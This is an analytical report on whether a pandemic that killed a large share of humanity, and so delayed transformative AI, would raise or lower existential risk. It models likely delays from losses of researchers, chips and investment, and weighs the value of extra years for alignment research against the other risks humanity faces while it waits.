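# Would a mass-mortality pandemic that delayed transformative AI help or harm AI safety?

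## What the question asks and what an answer requires

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm. Much of the field's thinking concerns how many years remain before AI is powerful enough to remake the economy, and whether researchers will know how to make it dependable by then. A pandemic that killed a large share of humanity in the meantime would kill researchers, engineers and the people who make chips and run power stations, and it would probably delay advanced AI.

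Some people argue that the delay would help because researchers would have more years to work on the technical problem. Others expect harm, either because the survivors would build AI less carefully in a poorer and more authoritarian world, or because industrial civilisation would break down and a later society would have to industrialise and attempt to build AI again. The question matters because funders and researchers have to divide limited effort between preventing pandemics and making AI safe, and each kind of work may affect how valuable the other is. Asking the question does not mean recommending harm to anyone, and a pandemic on this scale would be among the worst events in history whatever its effect on AI.

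### The terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that outdoes every living mathematician doesn't qualify until it changes work, production or government on that scale. *Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The fear behind much AI safety work is that someone will build transformative AI before anyone has learned to align it, and that this will cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential.

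*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides that outcome into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but can never regain influence over civilisation's direction. By the paper's criteria, a disaster is not existential if humans survive, keep or can rebuild enough of civilisation, and keep or can recover a real say over their future. A pandemic that killed half of humanity could meet those conditions. It would become existential only if the survivors never recovered, or if something they built later went irreversibly wrong.

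*Collapse* is a large and lasting loss of the capacities that sustain industrial civilisation, such as electricity grids, chip factories and high-yield farming. A few years of closed ports and rationing wouldn't count. A *catastrophic setback* is a catastrophe that returns civilisation to the technology of at least a century earlier.

### Three sizes of pandemic

A *mass-mortality pandemic* kills at least several per cent of humanity. Most estimates of excess deaths put Covid-19's toll below half of one per cent. Each percentage point of today's population is more than 80 million people, and the likely consequences change so much with scale that it helps to consider three bands separately.

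The lowest is a few per cent, based on the influenza of 1918, which killed about 1 to 5 per cent of the people then alive. Using modelling, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues estimate that respiratory pandemics cause an average of 2.5 million deaths a year, with the deaths from rare, huge pandemics averaged over the years between them. Even if all those deaths came from pandemics that killed exactly 1 per cent of today's population, such pandemics would occur only about once in 33 years. The real interval must be longer, because smaller and larger pandemics account for some of the deaths.

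The middle band runs from 10 to 50 per cent. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, but that figure covers only one region, and most of those people lived by farming the land around them. No population that depends on power grids and imported parts has suffered such losses.

A pandemic that killed 90 per cent or more of humanity would have no global precedent. It would leave about 800 million people or fewer, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* describes a disease far more contagious and deadly than any seen so far as possible in principle, which is a much weaker claim than calling it likely. Metaculus' *Pandemic series* (2016), a page on a public forecasting site, gives a community estimate of a 1 per cent chance that a natural pandemic catastrophe, if one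 happened, would cut the human population by 95 per cent or more. That estimate excludes engineered pathogens, which are the main concern at this level of mortality.

### Risk from AI and the long-run future

Whether the pandemic lowers the risk from AI is a different question from whether it improves humanity's long-run prospects. If civilisation collapsed and nobody ever made an advanced chip again, the risk from AI would be zero, and anyone counting only AI disasters would have to call the outcome a success. But humanity, permanently limited to pre-industrial technology, might have lost most of its potential, in which case the collapse would itself be an existential catastrophe.

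A pandemic might also make the future worse without ruining it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) sets extinction aside and considers how disasters would change survivors' politics and values, especially how far nations would still cooperate. A lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs, is called a *trajectory change*. A calculation of existential risk does not include such changes, so they have to be weighed separately.

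### What a delay does to different dangers

*State risk* grows with the time spent in a condition. For example, as long as countries have nuclear weapons, there is some chance of nuclear war each year. If the yearly chance of disaster is h, the chance of disaster over k extra years is 1 − (1 − h)^k, which is close to h × k when h is small. *Transition risk* comes once, from going through a change. Much of the danger of creating the first AI systems more capable than people is transition risk and depends on how well prepared people are at the time.

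A delay therefore adds state risk automatically, through more years of exposure, but reduces transition risk only if people use those years to prepare. They may use them badly, or the transition may become more abrupt in the meantime. For example, a *hardware overhang*, a stock of computing power that builds up or survives during a slowdown, could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities once work resumed.

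In the economic model of *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024), scientific progress makes engineered pathogens much easier to produce, and the annual risk of a biological catastrophe jumps. Clancy calls the period that follows the *time of perils*. If later science would reduce the danger, there is a case for speeding up science to shorten this period. In that case, a pandemic that slowed all of science would lengthen the period and raise the total risk, unless it also lowered the annual risk. Clancy uses the term only for biological dangers. More broadly, it means the period in which humanity can destroy itself but is not yet secure against doing so, and it includes dangers from AI.

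### The accounting

Call the present attempt to develop advanced AI safely the *first run*, and a later attempt made after a collapse the *rerun*. Whether the pandemic raises or lowers existential risk then depends on five probabilities:

- p0 is the chance that the first run ends in existential catastrophe if no mass-mortality pandemic happens.
- c is the chance that the pandemic brings about a collapse.
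- pA is the chance of existential catastrophe if the pandemic happens and civilisation does not collapse.
- r is the chance that, after a collapse, civilisation recovers far enough to attempt advanced AI again.
- p2 is the chance that the rerun ends in existential catastrophe.

Without the pandemic, the risk is p0. With it, the risk is

(1 − c)·pA + c·[1 − r·(1 − p2)]

The part before the plus sign covers the worlds in which civilisation doesn't collapse, and the part after it covers those in which it does. After a collapse, a good outcome requires that people rebuild (r) and then get through the time of perils again (1 − p2). Multiplying those two chances gives the probability of success after a collapse, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability of failure. The bracket therefore equals (1 − r) + r·p2, the chance that civilisation never recovers plus the chance that it recovers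 and fails at the second attempt. *Sisyphus risk*, the extra existential risk from having to repeat the time of perils, enters through the term r·p2. Outright extinction from the disease counts as a collapse without recovery.

The pandemic lowers existential risk only if the whole sum is smaller than p0, which is the same as requiring that

(1 − c)·(p0 − pA) > c·[1 − r·(1 − p2) − p0]

The left side is the gain from delay in worlds without a collapse, weighted by how likely those worlds are. The right side is the extra danger in worlds with a collapse. If pA is no lower than p0, there is no gain on the left, and the pandemic could reduce risk only if a collapsed civilisation had better prospects than an intact one. For that, the rerun would have to be safer than the first run, and recovery would have to be likely enough for the added safety to matter.

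If AI is the only danger in either run, counting only the risk from AI gives (1 − c)·pA + c·r·p2 in the same notation. This wrongly omits c·(1 − r), the chance that civilisation collapses and never recovers.

Most of the disagreement is about the values of these variables. pA combines the effect of extra years for alignment research, which would lower it, with the effects of poverty, repression and hostility between states, which could raise it. The value of c surely depends on the mortality band. The sum leaves out the deaths themselves and any trajectory change.

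### How near transformative AI is in late 2026

None of this applies unless the pandemic comes *before* transformative AI, and forecasters disagree enormously about how long "before" will last.

In November 2026 the short forecasts became shorter in response to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of a leading AI company by METR, a research non-profit. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own help with research. Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also disclosed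 that much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)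 describes the consensus in that community as being that the extreme risks are a few years away, not a few months.

Other forecasters give dates decades later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. To qualify, AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The same panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040, a question closer to the meaning of transformative AI. Experts on average gave a 24 per cent chance to an impact comparable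 to agriculture's and 11 per cent to one comparable to the rise of humans, or about one in three combined.

The spread partly reflects different definitions. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, covers an October survey of 103 AI researchers. In the survey, 22 per cent said artificial general intelligence already exists, while 52 per cent said reaching it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Similarly, a superhuman AI researcher could exist for some time before the economy changed as much as it did in the industrial revolution.

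Forecasters' recent record counts against the slow forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. The Institute's panel also answered in April and May, before METR's study. But 18 months is too short to test forecasts that run to mid-century well, and the forecasts for 2027 rely heavily on a report whose main evidence is secret. A window of a few years looks more likely than it did at the start of 2026, but one of several decades remains possible.

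### How likely such a pandemic is

Current forecasts cover catastrophes that kill more than 10 per cent of humanity, but not pandemics alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasters' estimates of the chance that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of some five-year period would die by its end. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 15 per cent from any cause and 10 per cent from AI. The five-point difference is not an estimate for pandemics, because subtracting one median from another doesn't necessarily give the median for the remaining causes, those causes include nuclear war and everything else besides AI, and a pandemic that someone caused with AI's help might be counted under AI. With rapid progress, most of the years to 2100 would also come after transformative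 AI, too late for a pandemic to delay it.

For pandemics as such the figures are older. The Center on Long-Term Risk reproduces a 2008 survey whose median respondent gave 10 per cent to an engineered pandemic that killed more than a billion people before 2100, and 5 per cent to a natural one. A billion deaths would be about 12 per cent of today's population. In 2022 some 170 superforecasters and subject experts debated such questions for months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Clancy reports their final median forecasts for a lower threshold, a pathogen that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years:

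| Pathogen and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered, domain experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered, domain experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a summary of the tournament, reports that only seven biorisk experts completed the closing survey. The figures for engineered pathogens may also be out of date. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain capabilities. Such an epidemic could be far smaller than a mass-mortality pandemic, so the fivefold rise is more informative here than the absolute risk.

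These odds depend heavily on when transformative AI arrives. A crude sum of the tournament's figures for engineered and natural pandemics gives a chance by 2030 of about 0.75 per cent using the superforecasters' forecasts and 2.2 per cent using the experts'. By 2050, the sums are about 3 and 13 per cent. Pandemics that kill a tenth of humanity or more must be less likely than that. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, a mass-mortality pandemic will very probably not come first.

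## How long a mass-mortality pandemic would delay advanced AI

If such a pandemic came first, the length of the delay would depend on what AI development ran short of and how fast the survivors could replace it. The companies that build the most capable systems need several things that mass death would affect differently: researchers, a growing supply of chips, electricity, investors' money, and customers whose spending persuades investors to continue.

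### What AI companies would lose

Few people work at the frontier of AI research, and most of them are fairly young. Covid-19 killed mainly old people, so it probably killed very few of these researchers. The influenza of 1918 killed unusually many people in their twenties and thirties, and a pandemic with the same pattern would kill a larger share of frontier researchers than of the whole population. Some of the dead would be safety researchers, and their loss would affect how useful a delay would be more than how long it would last.

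The delay would also depend on where researchers live. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, point out that AI expertise is clustered in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and think that losing thousands of experts there would plausibly set progress back by years. They make this point about war, and it only partly carries over to pandemics. A nuclear strike could kill most of the researchers in a city, but a pandemic that killed 30 per cent of everyone would, on average, leave 70 per cent of researchers alive, and they would still have their code and remember what had worked. Death rates can vary widely between cities, though. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020), a review of research on the fourteenth-century plague, gives death rates of about 60 per cent for Venice and Florence, 80 per cent for Trento and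 45 per cent for nearby Verona, while Milan was comparatively unscathed. Because so much of the AI field is in two places, the delay would depend partly on how badly the pandemic happened to hit them.

Chips would probably be the tightest constraint. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, a speculative blog essay by Karlin, quotes the historian Chris Miller on how a typical chip is produced. Teams in California and Israel design it from a British company's blueprints, and a factory in Taiwan makes it with pure silicon and special gases from Japan. Five companies in the Netherlands, Japan and California build most of the precision machines involved, and workers in Southeast Asia often package and test the chip.

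When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips. They quote its chairman, who said that an invaded factory would stop working because it depends on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis. In a pandemic, closed borders and deaths among suppliers' workers could also cut off that contact.

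This industry might survive one pandemic but fail in a deadlier one. Suppose that production depends on ten specialised jobs, and that only three people in the world can do each of them. If a pandemic kills 3 per cent of people at random, the chance that every job still has someone who can do it is above 99.9 per cent. At 30 per cent mortality the chance is about 76 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is about two in a million. These numbers are invented. Real factories have many more than ten jobs, usually with more than three people for each, and survivors can train replacements. But a real industry can also absorb losses up to some point and then stop altogether.

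Electricity would be less of a problem at first. Power stations would still stand, and with fewer people and idle factories to supply, they would have spare capacity for as long as operators, fuel and parts lasted. Adding capacity would be harder. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a thermal power station takes about four years to build, and that a nuclear one takes about a decade to plan, approve, build and connect.

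AI companies could run out of money before they ran out of anything physical. They build data centres in expectation of future sales, and investors who no longer expected those sales would stop paying. *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (2022) cites newspaper articles from 1918 reporting that output and sales fell across a wide range of industries because workers were absent, and that frightened people stayed away from theatres and cafes. The American recession of 1918–19 was short, however, and industrial output recovered within months. The Great Depression lasted much longer. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, applications for American utility patents fell by over 40 per cent and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s, although inventors kept producing new technology throughout the 1930s.

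### Why a pandemic differs from a war

A pandemic kills people but leaves data centres, power stations and chip factories standing, whereas a war can destroy those too. It also leaves *model weights*, the stored numbers that make up a trained AI system, on their servers, so survivors could immediately use the most capable existing systems. Jedwab and colleagues describe the Black Death as a comparatively "pure" demographic shock because it killed people but left tools, buildings, land and livestock untouched.

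But survivors couldn't take over a chip factory the way a medieval survivor could take over a dead neighbour's plough, because a chip factory needs thousands of specialists and deliveries from several continents. Existing chips would also only maintain current computing power, and AI companies have relied on increasing it every year. A pandemic that stopped chip production would therefore slow progress even if every data centre kept running. Researchers could still improve their algorithms, but over many years the stock of chips would shrink as they failed. If the stock instead outlasted the slowdown, it could become a hardware overhang.

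Karlin, a blogger, guesses from intuition that a conventional war between the United States and China would delay artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about five years, and a nuclear war by several decades. The reasons behind the five-year guess are broken supply chains, scarce capital and researchers who can no longer move between countries, and these would mostly apply to a severe pandemic as well.

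### A forecast from 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made one of the few numerical estimates of the chance that a pandemic delays AI. Their paper, written for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor. They call this "transformative AGI", a stricter standard than this report's definition of transformative AI because it requires cheap robots as well as capable software.

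They list ten necessary events, estimate the chance of each given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. Five events concern algorithms, learning speed, running costs, robots, and the supply of chips and power, and their combined chance is about 1 per cent. The other five require progress to avoid being disrupted by regulation, delay that AI itself causes or advises, war, pandemic and economic depression. The chance of all ten is 0.4 per cent.

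They reach the three figures for outside shocks as follows:

- **War:** they put the chance of severe war by 2042 at 40 per cent, mainly because China might invade Taiwan, and the chance that such a war pushes transformative AGI past the deadline at about 75 per cent. That leaves a 70 per cent chance of avoiding derailment by war.
- **Pandemic:** they give natural and engineered pandemics a 5 per cent chance each of pushing it past the deadline, which leaves a 90 per cent chance of avoiding both.
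- **Depression:** they expect a depression about once in 200 years, or a 10 per cent chance in twenty years, and assume that half of depressions would cause enough delay to matter. That leaves 95 per cent.

The estimate for natural pandemics starts from an annual risk of about 1 per cent for something like the 1918 influenza, or 18 per cent over twenty years. The estimated chance of derailment is only 5 per cent, which implies that most such pandemics are expected to do too little damage to matter or to come too late. Vaccines might arrive quickly, or the delay might be short. The estimate for engineered pandemics is also 5 per cent, reached by starting from forecasts of roughly 2 to 6 per cent and considering reasons to go lower and higher.

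We can infer little about the length of a delay from these odds, because they measure the chance of missing a date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043, will probably come in the last five years before then, so a setback of two or three years could count as a derailment.

One objection to the method is that multiplying ten uncertain numbers almost guarantees a small result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit this, but reply that they considered other routes to transformative AGI and made each estimate properly conditional on the others. Another objection is that the calculation includes five things that could slow AI down and nothing comparable that could speed it up. An international race, an investment boom, or scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI could each bring transformative AGI by the deadline when it would otherwise have come too late.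 If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, the probability of meeting the deadline rises from 0.4 per cent to more than 14 per cent.

The conditional estimates are also doubtful. If chip production had already expanded enormously, Taiwan would probably make a smaller share of the chips, so a war there would do less damage. A pandemic that hit one region especially hard would also do less damage.

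Of these objections, only the one about concentration affects the 90 per cent estimate for pandemics, because that estimate doesn't depend on the multiplication. A bigger problem is that the estimate covers twenty years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise anyone who expects transformative AGI within five or ten years to use substantially lower probabilities of derailment. If the 10 per cent risk from pandemics is spread evenly over twenty years, the risk in any four-year period is only about 2 per cent.

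Since 2023, progress has been faster than most forecasters expected. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would speed up its own development much before it was already transformative, partly because they thought progress depended more on willingness to spend than on the supply of clever people. METR's findings at Anthropic count against their doubt about AI speeding up its own development. Their forecast for 2043 also requires cheap robots, so this evidence doesn't refute it, but the long, slow progress they expected before then does look less likely.

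### What happened during Covid-19

Covid-19 is the only pandemic to have hit a modern AI industry, and it did not noticeably slow AI down. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind announced its protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 that November.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite Covid-19 as evidence that even a "mild" pandemic can disrupt chip supply for years. Many buyers did run short of chips. Carmakers cancelled orders early in 2020, couldn't get chips when demand returned, and built millions fewer cars in 2021 than planned. But total chip sales rose from about $412 billion in 2019 to about $440 billion in 2020 and $556 billion in 2021, by the Semiconductor Industry Association's count, as people bought laptops and companies bought computing services.

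Investment and research grew as well. Stanford University's AI Index reported about $68 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2020, 40 per cent more than in 2019, and about a third more journal articles on AI. Both figures make the year look somewhat better than it was, because the investment total includes takeovers and researchers had written some of the articles before the pandemic began.

Covid-19 is good evidence that lockdowns and a global recession need not delay AI, but much weaker evidence about the effects of mass death. It killed a tiny share of people of working age, and it struck when rich governments could borrow heavily to support their economies. AI researchers could also work from home, but remote work would not make up for the deaths of a laboratory's staff.

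### Would scarce labour speed up automation?

A pandemic that left employers short of workers could increase spending on AI, because labor shortages raise wages and higher wages make machines more worth buying. Suppose a machine costs as much as three workers and does the work of two, so nobody buys it. If wages then double and the machine's price stays the same, it becomes cheaper than the two workers it replaces. Some of the extra spending on AI would pay for further research.

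Jedwab and colleagues report that wages and income per head rose after the Black Death, although the gains lasted only in some parts of Europe. They describe a Malthusian view, in which survivors became better off because fewer people shared the same land. They also describe a Smithian view, in which the smaller population damaged the economy by shrinking the market and reducing specialisation and trade. A modern pandemic could have both effects, making labour expensive while shrinking the world market that justifies building a chip factory.

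It's even less clear that the plague made production more efficient. In *Microbes and Markets*, Clark (2001) compared English wages, land rents and returns on capital from 1210 to 1500 and found no sign that the plague affected the efficiency of farming. In a revised paper with the same title, Clark (2016) used wages and prices up to 1800 and found a surprising rise in efficiency after the plague, which disappeared once the population grew again in the sixteenth century. Clark's results differ so much, despite coming from similar records, that there is good reason not to rely on either.

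In LSE's *It's not just about the money*, the historian Jordan Claridge questions how scholars have calculated medieval wages. Even if money wages did rise quickly, grain stayed expensive in England for almost thirty years after the plague, which limited what those wages could buy.

Some historians credit the plague with labour-saving inventions. *Plagued by dear labour* describes James Belich's argument that expensive scribes encouraged the experiments that led to printing with movable type. But Gutenberg's press came about a century after the plague. The response to a labour shortage could be far quicker today because AI companies already sell a product that replaces labour, though the medieval evidence doesn't show how much quicker.

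Modern data come closer to the right timescale but involve far fewer deaths. In *Pandemics and Automation*, Saadi Sedik and Yoo (2021) studied the outbreaks of SARS in 2003, H1N1 influenza in 2009, MERS in 2012 and Ebola in 2014. Using data from 18 industries in 40 countries, they compared industrial robot installations after an outbreak with the number expected without one, allowing for differences between countries and industries and for the state of the world economy. Four years after an outbreak, firms had installed about 0.7 more robots per 1,000 employees than expected. In a version of the analysis that measured proportional change, robot adoption was about 20 per cent higher. The effect was statistically significant only for outbreaks with many cases or deaths, or with a serious economic downturn.

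The result supports the labour-scarcity argument less than it first appears to. Most of the country-level outbreaks in the sample are H1N1, which came during the global financial crisis. When Saadi Sedik and Yoo leave H1N1 out, they get a similar-sized but less precise effect. The outbreaks also killed hardly anyone in these countries. H1N1 had about 19,000 confirmed deaths worldwide, and the countries that the study counts as affected by Ebola are Spain, Britain, Italy and the United States. A smaller workforce therefore can't be why employers bought robots. More likely they feared future disruption or used a slump to reorganise, both of which Saadi Sedik and Yoo suggest.

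Covid-19 also had only a modest effect on automation. *An Analysis of International Use of Robots for COVID-19* (2021) found that most uses of robots did not displace workers. New ideas for using robots appeared quickly at first and then more slowly, possibly because reliable robots take time to build and program. Software spreads faster than robots, but installing more of an existing technology is different from inventing a better one. A rush to buy AI would bring transformative AI closer only if the money reached research and chips were still available.

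### When AI does part of the research

Because AI systems don't catch diseases, the deaths of human researchers should slow AI research less as AI does more of the work. Karlin argues that once AI substantially speeds up AI research, it has in effect begun to reproduce its own workforce, and losses of elite researchers matter less and less.

That point may already be close, if METR is right about how much AI now speeds up research at Anthropic. But METR's assessment relies heavily on the company's own evidence and doesn't show how well research would continue with fewer people.

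How much AI would protect research from the effects of a pandemic depends on whether it can replace people or only assist them. Suppose AI does half of a laboratory's research and a pandemic kills 30 per cent of the staff. If AI can take over any of the work people were doing, and there are enough chips to run it, the laboratory need not slow down. If AI can do only its own half, but can continue without the people who died, output falls by 15 per cent. If every project needs a person to choose the experiments and judge the results, output could fall by 30 per cent. The protection AI offers today is probably between these extremes, and it is increasing.

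AI systems that do research, however, need chips and electricity, and so does training new models. A company that lost staff and stopped receiving new chips would have to divide its existing chips between running these systems and training new ones. Automation therefore makes the delay depend less on deaths among laboratory staff and more on whether the chip industry keeps running.

### Working out the delay

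Suppose that transformative AI is five years away at the current pace of work, and a pandemic halves that pace for four years before it returns to normal. In those four years, the world does two years' worth of work. The remaining work takes three more years, so transformative AI arrives after seven years, a delay of two.

If scarce labour makes AI so profitable that, once the slump ends, work on it goes 20 per cent faster than before the pandemic, the last three years' worth of work would take two and a half years, and the delay would shrink to one and a half years. The 20 per cent is an assumption and is unrelated to the similar figure for robots.

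The result depends on how much work remained at the start:

| Work remaining at the current pace | Delay if the pace returns to normal | Delay if it then runs 20% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 5 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 years | 2 years | About 8 months |
| 20 years | 2 years | Minus 1 year |

With one year of work left, the survivors finish during the slump and never benefit from the faster pace. With twenty years left, the faster pace more than makes up for the slump, and transformative AI arrives a year early. The break-even point in this example is fourteen years of work left.

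A deeper slump would cause a much longer delay. If the pace falls to a tenth of normal for ten years and then to half of normal until the work is finished, five years' worth of work takes eighteen years, a delay of thirteen. The half-pace period accounts for four of those thirteen years. Recovery could be slow because a chip industry that had lost half its specialists might need a generation to train new ones and rebuild its suppliers.

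These examples suggest a range of delays for each size of pandemic, though the ranges are judgements, not the output of a tested model. A pandemic that killed a few per cent of humanity would probably delay transformative AI by a few months to two years. Covid-19 suggests the lower end, but a disease that mainly killed young adults might cause a delay of two years or more. At 10 per cent mortality, one to five years seems a reasonable estimate. At 50 per cent, the delay would more likely be one to three decades, even if civilisation did not collapse.

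A pandemic that killed 90 per cent of people or more would delay transformative AI by at least decades. Survivors would have old chips and old model weights, but probably no industry able to make new ones, and they would put growing food before restoring data centres. If civilisation collapsed, the delay would last as long as recovery took, perhaps centuries, and would be permanent if civilisation never recovered. Without a collapse, the delay would be between a few months and about three decades.

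Politics could lengthen any of these delays. Karlin suggests that if people blamed AI for a pandemic, rightly or wrongly, a worldwide taboo on the technology could follow. The taboo could delay AI long after chip factories had recovered, but governments would have to enforce it even against rivals who expected to gain from breaking it.

Whether a pandemic could bring transformative AI forward depends mostly on how much work was left when it struck. With five years of work left, progress after the four-year slump described above would have to run at three times its pre-pandemic pace just to cancel the delay, and nothing in the history of pandemics suggests an effect nearly that large. With twenty years left, a lasting increase of 12.5 per cent would be enough. Such an increase is imaginable after a pandemic that killed few researchers, left chip production intact, and frightened employers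 into automating. An early arrival is therefore a serious possibility only if the pandemic is small and transformative AI is still well over a decade away.

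## What the extra time would be worth to alignment research

A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity might delay transformative AI by one to five years, far longer than the delays of weeks that AI companies and their critics are now arguing over. In November 2026 Anthropic committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this rule, if kept up throughout the period of fastest progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months.

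The argument for extra time is that nobody yet knows how to align an AI system far more capable than its makers. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, gives the basic case for holding back more powerful systems: safety progress takes time, and developers need enough time for it at every stage. If the danger is large and research steadily reduces it, each year of delay preserves some of the future's expected value.

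### A model from 2022

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that if someone had built superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) in 2022, the chance of existential catastrophe would have been about 50 per cent. That guess lies between 90 per cent or more, for a world that had done no alignment work, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for this century, which assumes that humanity makes a serious effort.

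The paper then assumes that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so that solving the problem takes about fifty years. The constant rate is also a guess. Progress could slow as researchers use up the easier ideas, or speed up as more people join and the systems they study become more like transformative AI.

The paper weighs that gain against the other risks humanity faces while it waits. Using Ord's estimates, it puts the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers at about 0.003 percentage points, some 300 times smaller than the gain from a year of research. The risk from engineered pandemics and other new dangers that people might create is larger, at about 8 per cent over the century, close to Ord's figure for AI. The paper concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk when the risk from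 AI is high relative to the sum of the others, and to increase it when the risk from AI is relatively low.

The value of waiting depends on how fast the risks change, but that condition compares only their size. Waiting gains nothing if AI risk is 50 per cent and research does nothing to lower it, but it may be well worth it if the risk is only 5 per cent and falling by a point a year. Spread evenly over the century, the 8 per cent comes to 0.08 points a year, so the paper's figures favour delay by about twelve to one. The paper is more cautious because a dangerous technology could arrive suddenly.

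The margin is also less safe than it looks. The paper argues that estimating the research gain to within a factor of ten is good enough, because existential risks differ so much in size. That is precise enough to compare the gain with the risks from asteroids and nuclear war, but if research lowers AI risk by only 0.1 points a year, the gain barely exceeds the risk from new technologies.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) treats the same trade-off as a question of when to stop waiting and launch AGI. Waiting is worthwhile only while the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly risk of another existential catastrophe. If a year's work would raise the chance of a safe launch from 80 to 81 per cent, a proportional gain of 1.25 per cent, waiting that year is worthwhile only if the risk of another catastrophe is below about 1.25 per cent.

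Today's risk is probably far below that. But Ord's estimates are for a world that hasn't recently lost a large share of its people, and a damaged world could be more prone to war. Both models also assume that alignment research carries on as usual, which it might not after a pandemic.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) mostly finds that the best delays are short, because it counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

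In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with it, which is the life expectancy of someone whose risk of dying never rose above that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent.

The next model allows waiting. Safety work lowers the risk by a constant proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The wait that maximises expected years of life is

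(1/a) · ln[q·(m + a)/(m − n)]

Here q is the risk of launching now, m is today's yearly death rate (1/40), n is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and a is the rate of safety progress. If risk falls by 10 per cent a year, a is about 0.105. The formula then gives a wait of eight months when q is 20 per cent and over nine years when q is 50 per cent. When the logarithm is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

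| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety progress is slow, waiting is worthwhile only at the highest starting risks. When it is very fast, a short wait is enough, so the longest waits occur at rates in between. Bostrom also tries versions in which people value distant years less, live better after the launch, or dislike gambling with their lives. These change the numbers, sometimes by a lot, but long waits are still worthwhile only when the starting risk is high.

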